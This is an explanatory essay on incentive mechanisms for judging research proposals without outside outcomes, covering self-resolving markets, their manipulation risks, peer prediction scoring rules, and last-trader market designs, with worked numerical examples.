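In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the competitors' average preferences. To win, a reader should choose the faces she expects others to choose rather than the ones she finds prettiest. The others are doing the same, so she needs to guess what they think everyone else will pick.

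A market that pays on its own price is a beauty contest, and Dahan and colleagues accept that their experiments were too. In the three UCLA markets, students invented ideas for video games and then traded them. Before trading began, they divided 100 points among the games three times: by their own preferences, by what they thought others preferred, and by the prices they expected.

In all three markets, prices correlated more strongly with students' guesses about others' preferences than with the students' own preferences. The difference was small in the first market (0.91 versus 0.89) and large in the third (0.66 versus 0.32). The ranking may still be useful, because prices based on such guesses also reflect much of what the traders themselves prefer. Most people assume that others share their tastes, and the correlation between a student's own preferences and her guess about everyone else's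 averaged 0.61.

The prices in such a market reflect only what its own traders think. In the first two markets, students traded on the same eight games. One market was for the students who had invented the games, and the other was for students from another course. The two sets of prices were almost uncorrelated. The groups' tastes were also unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02, so each market may have measured its own group accurately. A funder who ran two markets on the same research proposals, with traders from two schools of thought, could get two unrelated rankings and have no outcome to use in choosing between them.

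It is also unclear how much the trading added. In the first two of these markets, the prices students predicted beforehand correlated at 0.93 and 0.94 with the actual prices, so a questionnaire could have given the organisers nearly the same ranking. In the third, the correlation was 0.63, and trading changed more. Students' estimates of the group's preferences improved after trading in all three markets, which suggests they learned something about one another.

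Preference markets can handle long lists of options because nobody has to trade every share. Dahan and colleagues suggest dividing the options among groups of traders, and they claim that one or two traders per option give stable prices. Their smallest market, in which 16 executives traded eight cars, gives little support for using so few, because its prices agreed poorly with those of the other three car markets.

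### Moving the price for profit

Paying traders based on the market's own price also removes the penalty for distorting it. In the opening section's trade, b was $100 and the public forecast was 0.3. Suppose this time that 0.3 is exactly right and Ann knows it, but she raises the forecast to 0.6 anyway by buying about 125 contracts for about $56.

If an outside event settles the contracts, they are worth 30 cents each on average, so she expects to get back about $38 and lose about $18. If the contracts pay the closing price and the price stays at 0.6, she collects about $75 and gains about $19. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger push.

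| Ann moves 0.3 to | Expected result if an outside event settles the market | Result if contracts pay the closing price and it stays where she left it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −$2.16 | +$2.26 |
| 0.6 | −$18.38 | +$19.20 |
| 0.9 | −$103.26 | +$79.42 |

When a market pays out on its own closing price, a trader who distorts the price more earns more, and the sponsor who funds the automated seller pays for that profit. The same trader would lose more money by distorting the price more if an outside result settled the market.

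Other traders can push the forecast back, but they risk losing money. Suppose Ben also knows that 0.3 is right and lowers the forecast from 0.6 to 0.3. If an event settles the market, he expects to gain about $18 whatever anyone does afterwards. If the contracts pay the closing price, he gains that much only if the forecast stays at 0.3. If Ann buys again and it closes at 0.6, Ben loses $19 and Ann makes a second profit of $19. Knowing the true chance helps Ben only if he can also predict who will give up first.

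Any price can therefore be stable. If everyone expects the market to close at 0.6, nobody can profit by moving the price away from 0.6, whether the true chance is 0.3 or 0.9.

The last trader has the surest profit, since nobody can trade after her and move the price back. Organisers have therefore tried to hide when trading will end. Dahan and colleagues usually ended it at a random moment, and General Electric did not announce a closing date.

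Paying on an average price also helps, because Ann's own purchases enter the average at the prices she paid, about 45 cents per contract. If other people had traded the same number of contracts at 30 cents, the average would be about 37 cents and Ann would lose about $9. She can profit only if other people later trade at higher prices than she did. Averaging therefore protects the market from one person's late push, but not from a crowd that follows her.

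Traders may want a high price for reasons unrelated to their portfolios, and no averaging rule can remove those reasons. General Electric promised $50,000 of research funding to the winning idea, while the best trader got an iPod. Spears and colleagues found that people who had submitted ideas tended to buy large quantities of shares in them at above-average prices. One bought 311 shares in his own idea, nearly a third of all the trading in it, and paid 37% more than the average price. He may have been protecting his chance of funding, or he may have believed his idea was the best. Spears and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell traders' intentions from their trades.

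Submitters at the technology company behaved differently. Only 14% of their purchase orders were for their own ideas, and their trades made up less than 7% of the volume in an average idea. Payments there were based on experts' ratings, and the organisers offered no research budget for reaching the highest price. The two markets also differed in size and trading rules, so the comparison can't show which of these differences restrained the submitters.

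*Predictocracy*, a 2007 book by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, proposed using markets for public and private decisions, including markets that settle without reference to any outside fact. In the simplest version, the market's price at a chosen time determines what everyone receives. The main objection, which Ben's position illustrates, is that a determined manipulator may sometimes be able to set the price at whatever level he likes. People who know better can confidently expect to profit from trading against him when facts settle the market, but they have no reliable reward for doing so when the price settles it. The danger is greatest where the price decides who gets public money, because the manipulator can then afford large trading losses. Later designs try to reduce this danger by scoring traders against one final report instead of a price.

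### Can shared impressions hold a price in place?

A market with no outside settlement could still produce sensible prices if traders all expect one another to be sensible. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) develop this defence in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, building on Abramowicz's work. They point out that a trader predicting the closing price has to guess what other traders are reacting to. The traders can't talk to each other, and the question is the only thing they can be sure everyone has seen. So each of them should answer it as asked and expect the rest to do the same, which the paper calls the "face value" hypothesis.

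They cite the stock market as a successful example of a market that resolves itself. Investors earn money when other investors pay more for their shares, yet they study companies' finances because they expect others to care about those finances. The comparison is weaker than it looks because companies pay dividends and publish their earnings every few months, so a share has some value even to an investor who never sells it. Dahan and colleagues similarly note that earnings and assets influence the price of a real share over the long run, whereas a share in a product idea in their own markets is backed only by traders' opinions.

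Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested the hypothesis with six people, who estimated the chance of drawing a black ball from each of a series of virtual urns containing black and white balls. Each minute, the traders learned the colours of balls drawn at random from the urn, and after five draws the market closed at an unannounced moment. In each of ten rounds, three people traded in a market that paid according to the true proportion of black balls, while the other three traded on the same urn in a market that paid according to the closing price. Traders always knew which kind of market they were in.

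The markets that paid on the closing price were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. That lead comes from a single round, in which the urn held 28% black balls and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014, respectively. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. These results suggest that the two payment rules performed about equally well, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the sample is too small to detect a difference.

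Some features of the experiment made honest trading easy. The instructions told traders in the self-resolving markets that the price was the market's estimate of the chance of drawing a black ball, which may have prompted them to treat it that way. Only four of the six traders could clearly explain afterwards how the two kinds of market paid out. Nobody had an outside reason to want a particular price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams did not test manipulation, though they suspected that the slightest sign of it might destroy the convention. The question about the urns also had a definite answer, and every trader got solid evidence about it.

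*Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a follow-up experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in which the two kinds of market were again about equally accurate on average. Prices in matching pairs of markets also moved together much more than prices in pairs chosen at random. This makes it less likely that the 2018 result was luck, but the objection about manipulation remains.

Other laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2011), groups of eight people traded a contract over nine periods, with a new clue arriving after each of the first eight. When one trader at a time received the clue privately, prices did not reflect the clues at all and instead settled on norms that the traders had developed among themselves. The traders failed to combine their information even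 though the contract paid out on an outside fact, which the experimenters revealed at the end. In a market that pays out on its own prices, traders have even less reason to depart from such a norm.

Traders can also coordinate on who wrote a proposal, which institution employs the author and whether the topic is fashionable. These are easier to judge than the worth of an untested idea, and each trader knows that the others can see them too. The price could therefore end up reflecting the author's reputation without anyone intending to manipulate it. Removing names would partly help, as in General Electric's market, where participants knew each other only by their trading names, but traders could still see whether a topic was fashionable.

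Traders who share their evidence have more to coordinate on. In *Collective Intelligence in Science*, Osipov and Osipov (2026) propose adding a chat to a self-resolving play-money market, so that experts on an open scientific hypothesis can explain what they know as they trade. They argue that this system can easily reach an equilibrium in which participants share their private information directly. General Electric gave every idea in its 2006 market a discussion forum, but one idea drew 25 comments and none of the others drew more than six.

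## Can people be paid for honest judgements by comparing them with one another?

In a market that pays on its closing price, every trader has to guess where the crowd will take the price. An organiser can remove the price by asking reviewers for their judgements in private, but then has to decide how much to pay for each judgement. If nobody will ever learn which proposals were good, the organiser can only compare each reviewer's judgement with those of other reviewers. Paying people based on such comparisons is called peer prediction.

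### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose 80% of the proposals in a pool are strong, and each reviewer judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time. A reviewer reports "strong" or "weak" and earns $1 if a second reviewer, who has read the same proposal separately, gives the same answer. If everyone is honest, 62% of all reports say "strong" (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 38% say "weak".

Now she reads a proposal and thinks it is weak. Strong proposals are so common that there is still a 63% chance that this one is strong. The chance that the second reviewer says "strong" is therefore 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3, or 0.55. She expects 55 cents if she says "strong" and 45 cents if she truthfully says "weak". Every reviewer in her position faces the same choice, so they could all end up saying "strong".

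The same thing can happen with online ratings. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with other buyers gives her a reason not to report the bad experience.

One repair is to pay more for agreement on the rarer answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called the peer truth serum, in which the organiser divides each payment by how common the answer usually is. With a base payment of $1, and with 62% of answers usually "strong" and 38% "weak", two reviewers who agree on "strong" each get $1.61, and two who agree on "weak" each get $2.63.

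| What she thinks | Expected payment for "strong" | Expected payment for "weak" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | $1.07 | $0.89 |
| Weak | $0.89 | $1.18 |

Honest answers now earn the most in both rows. The repair works as long as a second reviewer is more likely to call a proposal "weak" if the first reviewer thinks it is weak than if she thinks it is strong. Here those chances are 45% and 34%. Paying for plain agreement needs a much stronger condition: a reviewer who thinks "weak" must expect "weak" to be the second reviewer's most likely answer.

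### What the organiser has to know

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named peer prediction in a 2005 *Management Science* paper. In their method, each reviewer reports only what she thought of the proposal. The organiser uses her report to calculate the probability that a second reviewer, the reference agent, will say "strong", then scores this forecast against the reference agent's actual report using any proper scoring rule.

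In the running example, a report of "strong" implies a 66% chance that the reference agent says "strong", and a report of "weak" implies a 55% chance. Suppose the organiser pays $110 plus $100 times the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the reference agent's answer.

| Her report | Payment if the reference agent says "strong" | Payment if the reference agent says "weak" | Her expected payment if she thinks "strong" | Her expected payment if she thinks "weak" |
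| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Strong" | $68.64 | $1.74 | $45.98 | $38.71 |
| "Weak" | $50.69 | $29.56 | $43.54 | $41.24 |

A reviewer who judges the work "weak" does best by saying so, provided she expects the reference agent to be honest and trusts the organiser to do the sums correctly. This holds even though the reference agent will probably disagree with her, because the organiser has allowed for that. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself.

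The organiser has to know what share of proposals is strong and how often reviewers make mistakes. The reviewers have to hold the same beliefs, make mistakes that are independent given a proposal's quality, and care only about their average earnings. An error in the organiser's assumptions can reverse the incentive to be honest. If the organiser wrongly believes that half of the proposals are strong, a report of "weak" becomes a forecast that the reference agent will probably say "weak" too. A reviewer who knows that the true share is 80% expects to earn $3.40 more by lying.

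Miller and colleagues propose estimating these quantities from past reviews. The payments depend only on how often honest reviewers give each pair of answers, which an organiser can count without learning which proposals were good. But the past reviews must have been honest and about similar proposals, and a new research direction may have no such reviews.

The payments in the table also give reviewers little reason to read carefully. A reviewer who skips the reading and always says "strong" earns $43.22 on average when her peers are honest. Reading raises this by 96 cents, to $44.18. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all payments to reward more effort. If reading one proposal takes $100 worth of a reviewer's time, the organiser has to multiply the payments by about 104, and the best and worst payments for a single proposal then differ by almost $7,000.

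### Asking people to predict one another

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets round the organiser's ignorance by asking each person two questions. One is for her own answer, and the other is what share of people she thinks will give each answer. Her payment has two parts:

information score = ln(x/y),

where x is the share of people who gave the same answer as she did and y is the average share that people predicted for that answer (a geometric average), and

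prediction score = the sum, over all the possible answers, of x × ln(p/x),

where p is the share she predicted for each answer and x is the actual share. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when her predictions are exactly right.

Suppose 40% of reviewers say that a proposal deserves funding, when people had expected 25% to say so. Each of those reviewers gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60% of reviewers each get ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, because people had expected 75% to give their answer. The minority earns more than the majority because its answer was more common than people predicted. A reviewer who had predicted a 25–75 split also loses 0.05 on her prediction score.

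Honesty pays because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. A reviewer who finds a proposal weak has reason to think it is weak, so she expects more "weak" reports than someone who liked it would. The average prediction includes the predictions of people who liked it, so she expects it to underestimate the share of "weak" reports. In the 80% pool, with many reviewers, someone who thinks "weak" expects an information score of about 0.07 if she says so and −0.17 if she says "strong".

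The same comparison can help to rank proposals. Suppose good long shots convince 40% of reviewers and bad ones convince 10%. Reviewers who cannot tell which kind they have will predict something in between, perhaps 25%. A result of 40% then suggests the proposal is a good long shot, even though a majority vote would have rejected it. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes data in *Nature* on this way of choosing among answers, which treats an answer that is more popular than people predicted as more likely to be true, and the people who chose it as better informed.

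This inference fails if people mispredict for some other reason. A proposal from a suddenly fashionable field might get 40% support, more than reviewers predicted, because they had not noticed how many colleagues had also changed their minds. Prelec's proof also assumes very many respondents who started from the same beliefs, though later versions work with small groups. With five reviewers, x moves by 20 percentage points if one changes her mind.

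Reciprocal scoring, the method of Karger, Monrad and colleagues, pays people only for predicting one another's forecasts. It is easy to explain and needs no assumptions about how common strong proposals are, but it can discourage people from using the private knowledge the organiser wants.

Suppose a reviewer in the 80% pool thinks a proposal is weak and honestly puts the probability that it is strong at 63%. An honest second reviewer will say either 63% or 90%, depending on what he thought of it. She expects him to say 78% on average, so if her pay depends on the squared error between her answer and his, her best answer is 78%. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who liked the proposal will say 81% instead of 90%. If the second reviewer also reasons this way, his two possible answers are only three points apart. Each further round of reasoning narrows the gap, until everyone gives the same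 number regardless of what they thought of the proposal.

The loss is smaller when forecasters share their evidence and arguments first, because they then have fewer private impressions. Reciprocal scoring should therefore work better for teams that discuss a question than for reviewers who read alone. Some self-resolving markets instead score everyone against a last participant who has seen all the earlier reports.

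### When everyone gives the same answer

All the guarantees of honesty so far assume that the other reviewers are honest. If they all say "strong" without reading the proposals, a reviewer who wants to match them should say "strong" too. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable situation in which everyone gives the same report whatever they believe. It can pay better than honesty, as the average earnings per proposal in the 80% pool show.

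| Payment rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone says "strong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 for agreement | $0.58 | $1.00 |
| Agreement divided by the usual frequency of the answer | $1.11 | $1.61 |
| Agreement divided by the answer's frequency in the current reports | $1.11 | $1.00 |
| Miller and colleagues' method, with the payments above | $44.18 | $68.64 |
| Agreement on the same proposal minus agreement on different ones | $0.05 | $0.00 |

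Dividing by the usual frequency makes it even more profitable to agree on the rare answer. If everyone says "weak", everyone earns $2.63. The organiser can remove this temptation by using the frequencies in the current batch of reports instead, because an answer that everyone gives then has a frequency of 100% and earns only $1. This requires a batch large enough to estimate the frequencies.

The last row of the table describes a rule called correlated agreement, which Zhang and colleagues also examine. Two reviewers judge several proposals. A reviewer gains a point if her answer on one proposal, the bonus task, matches her peer's. She loses a point if that answer matches her peer's answer on a different proposal, the penalty task. Reviewers who always say "strong" gain a point and lose a point, so they earn nothing. Honest reviewers match on the same proposal 58% of the time and on different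 proposals 53% of the time, so they earn about five cents per proposal. This falls quickly as judgements get worse, to about one cent if reviewers are right only 60% of the time.

### How many proposals does this take?

Penalty tasks need a batch of similar judgements. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) work out how large the batch must be. They look for payments whose average is zero when two reviewers' reports are unrelated and never rises when either reviewer distorts her answers. Both properties must hold however the reviewers' judgements are related, so that the organiser doesn't need to know the relationship in advance.

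They prove that no useful payment of this kind exists if the two reviewers share only a fixed three proposals or fewer. With four or five shared proposals and two possible answers, the only such payment, apart from rescaled versions of it, is Yuqing Kong's determinant mutual information. With six, other rules become possible. Aznag and colleagues report that Kong later extended the result to more than two possible answers and found that reviewers must share at least twice as many proposals as there are possible answers. Two reviewers would therefore need to share at least ten proposals if they used a five-point scale, and twenty if they used a ten-point scale.

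The simplest form of Kong's rule splits four proposals into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if both reviewers called the same proposal strong and the other weak, −1 if each called a different proposal strong and the other weak, and 0 if either reviewer gave both proposals the same answer. The organiser multiplies the two pairs' scores and pays, say, $4 times the result. Perfect reviewers would average $1 in a pool where half the proposals are strong.

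Honest reviewers in the 80% pool would do far worse. They would receive nothing about 95% of the time, gain $4 in 2.7% of cases and lose $4 in 2.5%, for an average gain of one cent. The rule makes honesty the best strategy on average, but no reviewer could notice this from her own earnings. Aznag and colleagues derive a version with the least possible noise for any given number of proposals, and larger batches reduce the noise further. Their results are mathematical, and they did not test them on data.

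They also show that the average number of proposals can fall below three if the organiser sometimes asks for many more. But in their quickest method, if each reviewer repeats her first answer on the second proposal, one of them is then paid according to how long she takes to give that answer again. She can raise her payment by avoiding that answer for as long as she is willing to keep reviewing.

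The proofs for all these rules also treat the tasks as random draws from one pool, which may not hold for research proposals. A batch might contain ten proposals in a field that reviewers like and ten in a field they dislike. If every reviewer rates the first ten "strong" and the other ten "weak", two reviewers always agree on the same proposal and agree on different ones only about half the time. Correlated agreement then pays them about 50 cents per proposal, ten times what reviewers earned by reading honestly in the earlier example. Reviewers who share a prejudice will do this without planning it. An organiser could compare proposals only within a field, but a small funder may not have enough proposals in each field.

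### Bonuses and fear of losses

Most of these guarantees are about average payments. A reviewer might care more about reaching a particular score, for example because the funder invites only the top scorers back. Under the peer truth serum, the top payment for one proposal is $2.63, which a reviewer gets when she and her peer both say "weak". An honest reviewer gets it 17% of the time, while one who always says "weak" gets it 38% of the time but earns less on average.

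Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, called stochastic dominance. If her peers are honest, a reviewer must be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. They find that none of the existing rules they examine achieves this without strong assumptions.

One way to achieve it is to turn the score into a lottery, so that a reviewer with 70% of the maximum score has a 70% chance of a fixed prize. Miller and colleagues suggested lottery payments in 2004 for reviewers who dislike risk. But a single draw adds noise to the reward. When reviewers are scored on plain agreement over 100 questions, it makes the payment ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the lost sensitivity by dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate draw for each.

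In their other solution, enforced agreement, the organiser decides beforehand how many "strong" and "weak" answers each reviewer may give. If a reviewer exceeds the limit for one answer, a random selection of those answers are switched to the other. She then earns money for plain agreement. Since she cannot increase the number of "strong" answers, she can only choose which proposals get them. If she thinks one proposal is strong and another is weak, she expects 1.11 agreements from labelling them honestly and 0.89 from swapping the labels.

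Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement meets the stronger standard for questions with two answers, as long as reviewers' judgements are positively correlated. The proof does not hold for questions with three or more answers. They also tested the rules on simulated reviewers, basing how often the reviewers agreed on two sets of human labels. One set recorded whether people judged chemical compounds suitable for synthesis, and the other recorded how people rated the sentiment of 300 tweets. In a simulation with 50 reviewers and 500 tasks based on the chemistry labels, enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort.

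### Scoring whole rankings

A funder who wants a ranking can ask reviewers which of two proposals is better. This also removes the safe answer. "Strong" was safe because most proposals were strong, but if reviewers know nothing about proposals A and B before reading them, "A is better than B" is as likely as the reverse.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay reviewers according to Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are. For each pair of proposals, a reviewer gains a point if her peer put them in the same order and loses a point if not. Ten proposals make 45 pairs. If two reviewers agree on 30 pairs and disagree on 15, each scores 15 points.

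They prove that an honest ranking gives a reviewer the best chance of reaching any given score, if the other reviewers are honest and two conditions hold. The proposals must all look equally promising before anyone reads them, and each reviewer must be more likely to see any two proposals in the right order than in the wrong one. Reviewers can differ in skill, and the organiser doesn't need to know how skilled they are. Reviewers can also rank only some of the proposals, or just name their top five, which helps when there are fifty to read. But a comparison can earn money only if another reviewer has compared the same two proposals.

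Reviewers can still reach an equilibrium that reveals nothing about their judgements. For example, if everyone submits the list in alphabetical order, everyone gets the maximum score of 45. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each reviewer the items in a different random order with different labels, so there is no common list to copy. If reviewers can't coordinate on anything else, honest ranking then pays more on average than any other joint strategy, except for everyone reversing their honest ranking, which pays the same.

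Chen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated reviewers who met the conditions. In 600 trials, with 25 reviewers ranking 30 items, honest reviewers had better chances than those who submitted random rankings, as the proof predicts. They then treated real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi as honest. A person's average payment fell steadily as they made more random swaps in her ranking. The stronger guarantee did not hold at every payment level, which is not surprising, since people's tastes in sushi differ and there is no correct order. Reviewers of research proposals also differ in taste, so a test on proposals might give results closer to those for sushi than to those from the simulations.

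### What real reviewers might do

Simulated reviewers follow whatever strategy the programmer gives them, so simulations can show what honesty earns but not whether people would be honest. They might not be, because under several of the rules in the table of uninformative equilibria, people could earn more by all giving the same answer. The sushi rankings came from people, but the payments were calculated afterwards and so could not have affected how anyone ranked.

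Some older experiments tested parts of these methods on people. Miller and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Jensen and Peterson that compared three proper scoring rules and found that the choice of rule made essentially no difference to the probabilities people gave. People had trouble understanding rules that could both pay and charge them. An organiser can avoid this problem by adding a fixed sum to every payment. Miller and colleagues also report that lottery payments are an imperfect but effective way to deal with dislike of risk, especially when people understand the procedure well.

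The later methods are harder for reviewers to understand. Few reviewers could check that a product of two pair scores rewards honesty, and those who don't believe it may give the answer they expect from everyone else because it feels safer. Lehmann (2024), a review of the truth serum and its successors, suggests that simple and intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply. Of the methods here, a quota of "strong" answers and a payment for similar rankings are probably the easiest to explain.

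A funder should also compare any such scheme with paying reviewers a flat fee, which gives them no financial reason to lie or to read carefully. Many people report honestly without pay, and eBay users left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large sample from 1999. Badly designed payments can give reviewers a new reason to lie, as the $1 payment for agreement does.

Payments this small cannot outweigh a large personal stake in the result. Under the payments for Miller and colleagues' method, a reviewer who thinks a proposal is weak gains $2.53 by saying so. If the applicant is a friend, or the grant would bring money to her own field, $2.53 is not enough to make her say it. In several of the schemes, two reviewers can also raise each other's pay by agreeing on their answers in advance, which is hard to prevent in a field where most reviewers know one another.

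### Agreeing on something easier to see

Like traders in an idea market, reviewers can coordinate without communicating, by judging something easier to assess than quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of ranking papers by their authors' institutions, and they accept that their method works less well when such signals are available.

Suppose 62% of the proposals come from famous institutions, and reviewers call exactly those proposals "strong". The overall share of "strong" reports is the same as before, so an organiser who checks only the totals won't notice. Each reviewer earns $2.00 per proposal under the peer truth serum, compared with $1.11 for honest reading. Correlated agreement pays $0.47 instead of $0.05, and Kong's rule pays an average of $0.89 instead of $0.01. The rules that are best at making constant answers unprofitable reward judging by institution the most, relative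 to honesty, because they pay for any relationship between two people's reports, whatever its cause.

Removing names doesn't hide the quality of the English or the number of equations, and language models have made polished writing a poor guide to how much work went into it. In a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-prediction makes things worse*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied evaluators who could rely on signals like these instead of careful reading. The alternative to comparing reviewers with one another is to check some of their reports against a trusted judgement, which costs money but rewards them for seeing what a careful reader would see.

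### Does a rare but correct view pay?

These payments can work even when a reviewer holds an unpopular view. Under the peer truth serum, a reviewer who thinks a proposal is "weak" expects $1.18 for saying so, although she will probably disagree with her peer. Reading more carefully than others can also raise her expected payment. If she spends a month on a weak proposal and becomes certain that it is weak, she knows that an ordinary reviewer has a 70% chance of also judging it weak, so she expects $1.84 for saying "weak" and 48 cents for saying "strong".

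She has an incentive to lie when she sees something that other people miss altogether. Suppose she finds a subtle error in a proposal that looks strong to ordinary reviewers, 70% of whom will call it strong. She expects 79 cents for an honest "weak" and $1.13 for "strong". Under Miller and colleagues' method with the payments above, the lie is worth $4.22. She will probably tell the truth if she doesn't realise that others have missed the error, but people who find such errors often know how rarely others find them.

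A reviewer who sees unusual promise in a proposal is in the same position. If she ranks nine of ten proposals in the same order as all her peers, but puts the tenth first where they put it last, she disagrees with each of them on nine pairs. Under the ranking method, her score falls from 45 to 27. Yet her ranking might be the most valuable one to a funder looking for neglected research directions.

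The Bayesian truth serum can treat a small minority better if the minority is larger than people expected. If two reviewers out of fifty favour a proposal when the average prediction was 1%, each gets an information score of ln(0.04/0.01), or 1.39. If the average prediction was 5%, the same two reviewers get −0.22. A reviewer with an insight that nobody else shares can't raise the numerator, which is the share of reviewers who gave her answer, because private reports give her no chance to persuade anyone. She can only hope that the organiser pays a judge to read her reasons.

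## Can a market settle itself without an outside outcome?

A reviewer with an insight nobody else shares is more likely to earn something from it if people report in turn, because later reviewers see her forecast before making their own. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen built a self-resolving market on this idea in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The market uses the last trader's report in place of the outcome.

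### Paying traders by the last report

The market runs in four steps.

1. The organiser announces an opening forecast, such as a 50% chance that a proposal is strong.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each reads the proposal, sees every earlier forecast and replaces the latest one with her own.
3. After each report, the organiser draws lots and closes the market with a small probability, α.
4. At the close, the last k traders receive a flat fee. The organiser scores everyone else against the final report.

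A trader who moved the forecast from q to q' receives

b × [r × ln(q'/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q')/(1 − q))],

where r is the final forecast. This is Hanson's market scoring rule with r in place of a yes or no, a version known as cross-entropy scoring. With b = $100, a trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $16.70 if the market closes at 80% and loses $17.19 if it closes at 40%. The scored payments cancel in the usual way, so the sponsor of a market that opens at 50% can lose at most $69 on them, plus the flat fees.

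### Why the last trader can stand in for the truth

In the 80% pool, a reviewer who thought a proposal had a 63% chance of being strong had an incentive under reciprocal scoring to report 78%, because the second reviewer hadn't seen her forecast.

Now suppose he sees her 63% before he reports. He will say 80% if he likes the proposal and 42% if he doesn't, and she expects his report to average exactly 63%. She would expect the same average from a trader fifty places later, provided everyone in between reports honestly. Her best forecast of the last report is therefore her own belief, because if she could predict that better-informed people would end up above 63%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate.

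A trader can profit by lying if later traders believe her. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the forecast stands at 50% and the first trader's private information will move her to either 49% or 99%. The second and last trader knows almost nothing, so he roughly repeats her forecast. Suppose her information supports 49%. With b = $100, she earns about two cents for reporting that honestly. If she reports 99% instead, he does too, and she earns about $64. If many well-informed traders had followed her and brought the forecast back to 49% on average, the same lie would have cost her $166.

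A milder example shows how a trader's influence fades. The forecast is 30%, reviewers are right 70% of the time, and the trader thinks the proposal is weak. Her honest forecast of 16% earns her $5.66 on average, however many people follow. She is tempted to report 50%, which would be her honest forecast if she had liked the proposal.

| Informed reports after hers | Final forecast she expects if she lies | Expected profit from the lie |
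| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | $8.72 |
| 1 | 44% | $4.04 |
| 3 | 37% | −$2.11 |
| 6 | 30% | −$7.97 |
| No limit | 16% | −$20.50 |

A trader earns more by lying than by being honest only if no informed trader comes after her. The organiser pays the last k traders a flat fee because scoring them could reward a lie, since too few people trade after them to offset their influence.

### How many later traders the proof requires

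One informed follower was enough in that example, but an organiser needs a number that works for every trader. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, if everyone else is honest, when

k > ln[ ln(R) × (R − 1/R) / (8 × (τη(1 − η))²) ] ÷ [−ln(1 − δ)], with R = (1 − η)/η.

The formula depends on three features of the private impressions that traders form when they read:

- δ measures how much the least informed trader learns. It is 1 minus the overlap between the impressions that strong and weak proposals give her, so it is zero if she learns nothing.
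- η is the lowest probability of any impression, which limits how convincing a single impression can be.
- τ is the smallest difference in strength between two impressions, measured by the logarithms of their likelihood ratios.

For reviewers who either like or dislike a proposal and are right 70% of the time, δ is 0.083, η is 0.3 and τ is 1.69. The formula gives 5.3, so the organiser needs six later traders. It also gives six for reviewers who are right 60% or 90% of the time, because a less accurate reviewer has less influence for the later traders to dilute.

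Finer judgements need far more people. With δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, k rises to 175. When τ is small, a trader can shade her report slightly, for example from "fairly promising" to "promising". She loses so little by doing this that even slight influence on the last trader makes it worthwhile. If δ also falls to 0.01, because some reviewers can barely tell strong proposals from weak ones, k must be 889.

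An organiser who accepts a small incentive to lie needs fewer later traders. In the case that needs 175, having 106 is enough to keep the gain from any lie below $2.31 when the forecast is at 50% and b is $100.

The formula is also slightly too generous when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%, because the proof uses a bound that fails there. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time and six later traders, a direct calculation shows that lying becomes profitable once the forecast drops below about 1%. The gain is only a few cents, so this hardly matters in practice.

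The size of the market matters more. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting α to 1/(T + k), where T is the number of traders the organiser wants to score on average. With T = 20, a proposal needs an average of 26 traders if k is 6, and 195 if k is 175. The Boomtown market attracted 39 traders for all 22 of its hypotheses. A trader's chance of receiving only the flat fee is 1 − (1 − α)^k, which is 21% when k is 6 and 59% when k is 175.

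Random closing is also a problem for a funder who wants a ranking. Even in the smaller design, about one market in nine closes after three reports or fewer, and one in ten runs to 60 or more. The funder would then be comparing a forecast based on two people's reading with one based on sixty's. She could keep collecting reports after the draw, but the extra people would know that their reports no longer affected anyone's pay.

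An organiser can avoid random closing by putting k trusted people at the end. According to Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, Graefe and Weinhardt did something similar in 2008 by settling long-term markets on the outcome of separate markets for experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this works only if the organiser already knows who the experts are, in which case she has less need of a market. Six trusted reviewers per proposal could also serve as a decent grant panel without a market.

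Two other variations have clearer drawbacks. The organiser can run two separate markets on each proposal and score each against the other, but each market then collects only half the information. She can instead score each trader against the person k places later, which pays people sooner. But if k is even, traders can exploit this by alternating between forecasts of 1% and 99%. Each trader then makes a $450 profit by moving the forecast as far as possible while agreeing with the person who determines her pay. Scoring traders against a single final report prevents this.

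### Research proposals and the proof's assumptions

The proof assumes that the question has a true answer, even if nobody ever learns it, and that each trader's impression is evidence about that answer. "Would this method beat the named alternative?" meets both assumptions, but "Is this direction important?" may not, because reviewers who mean different things by "important" do not have evidence about the same fact.

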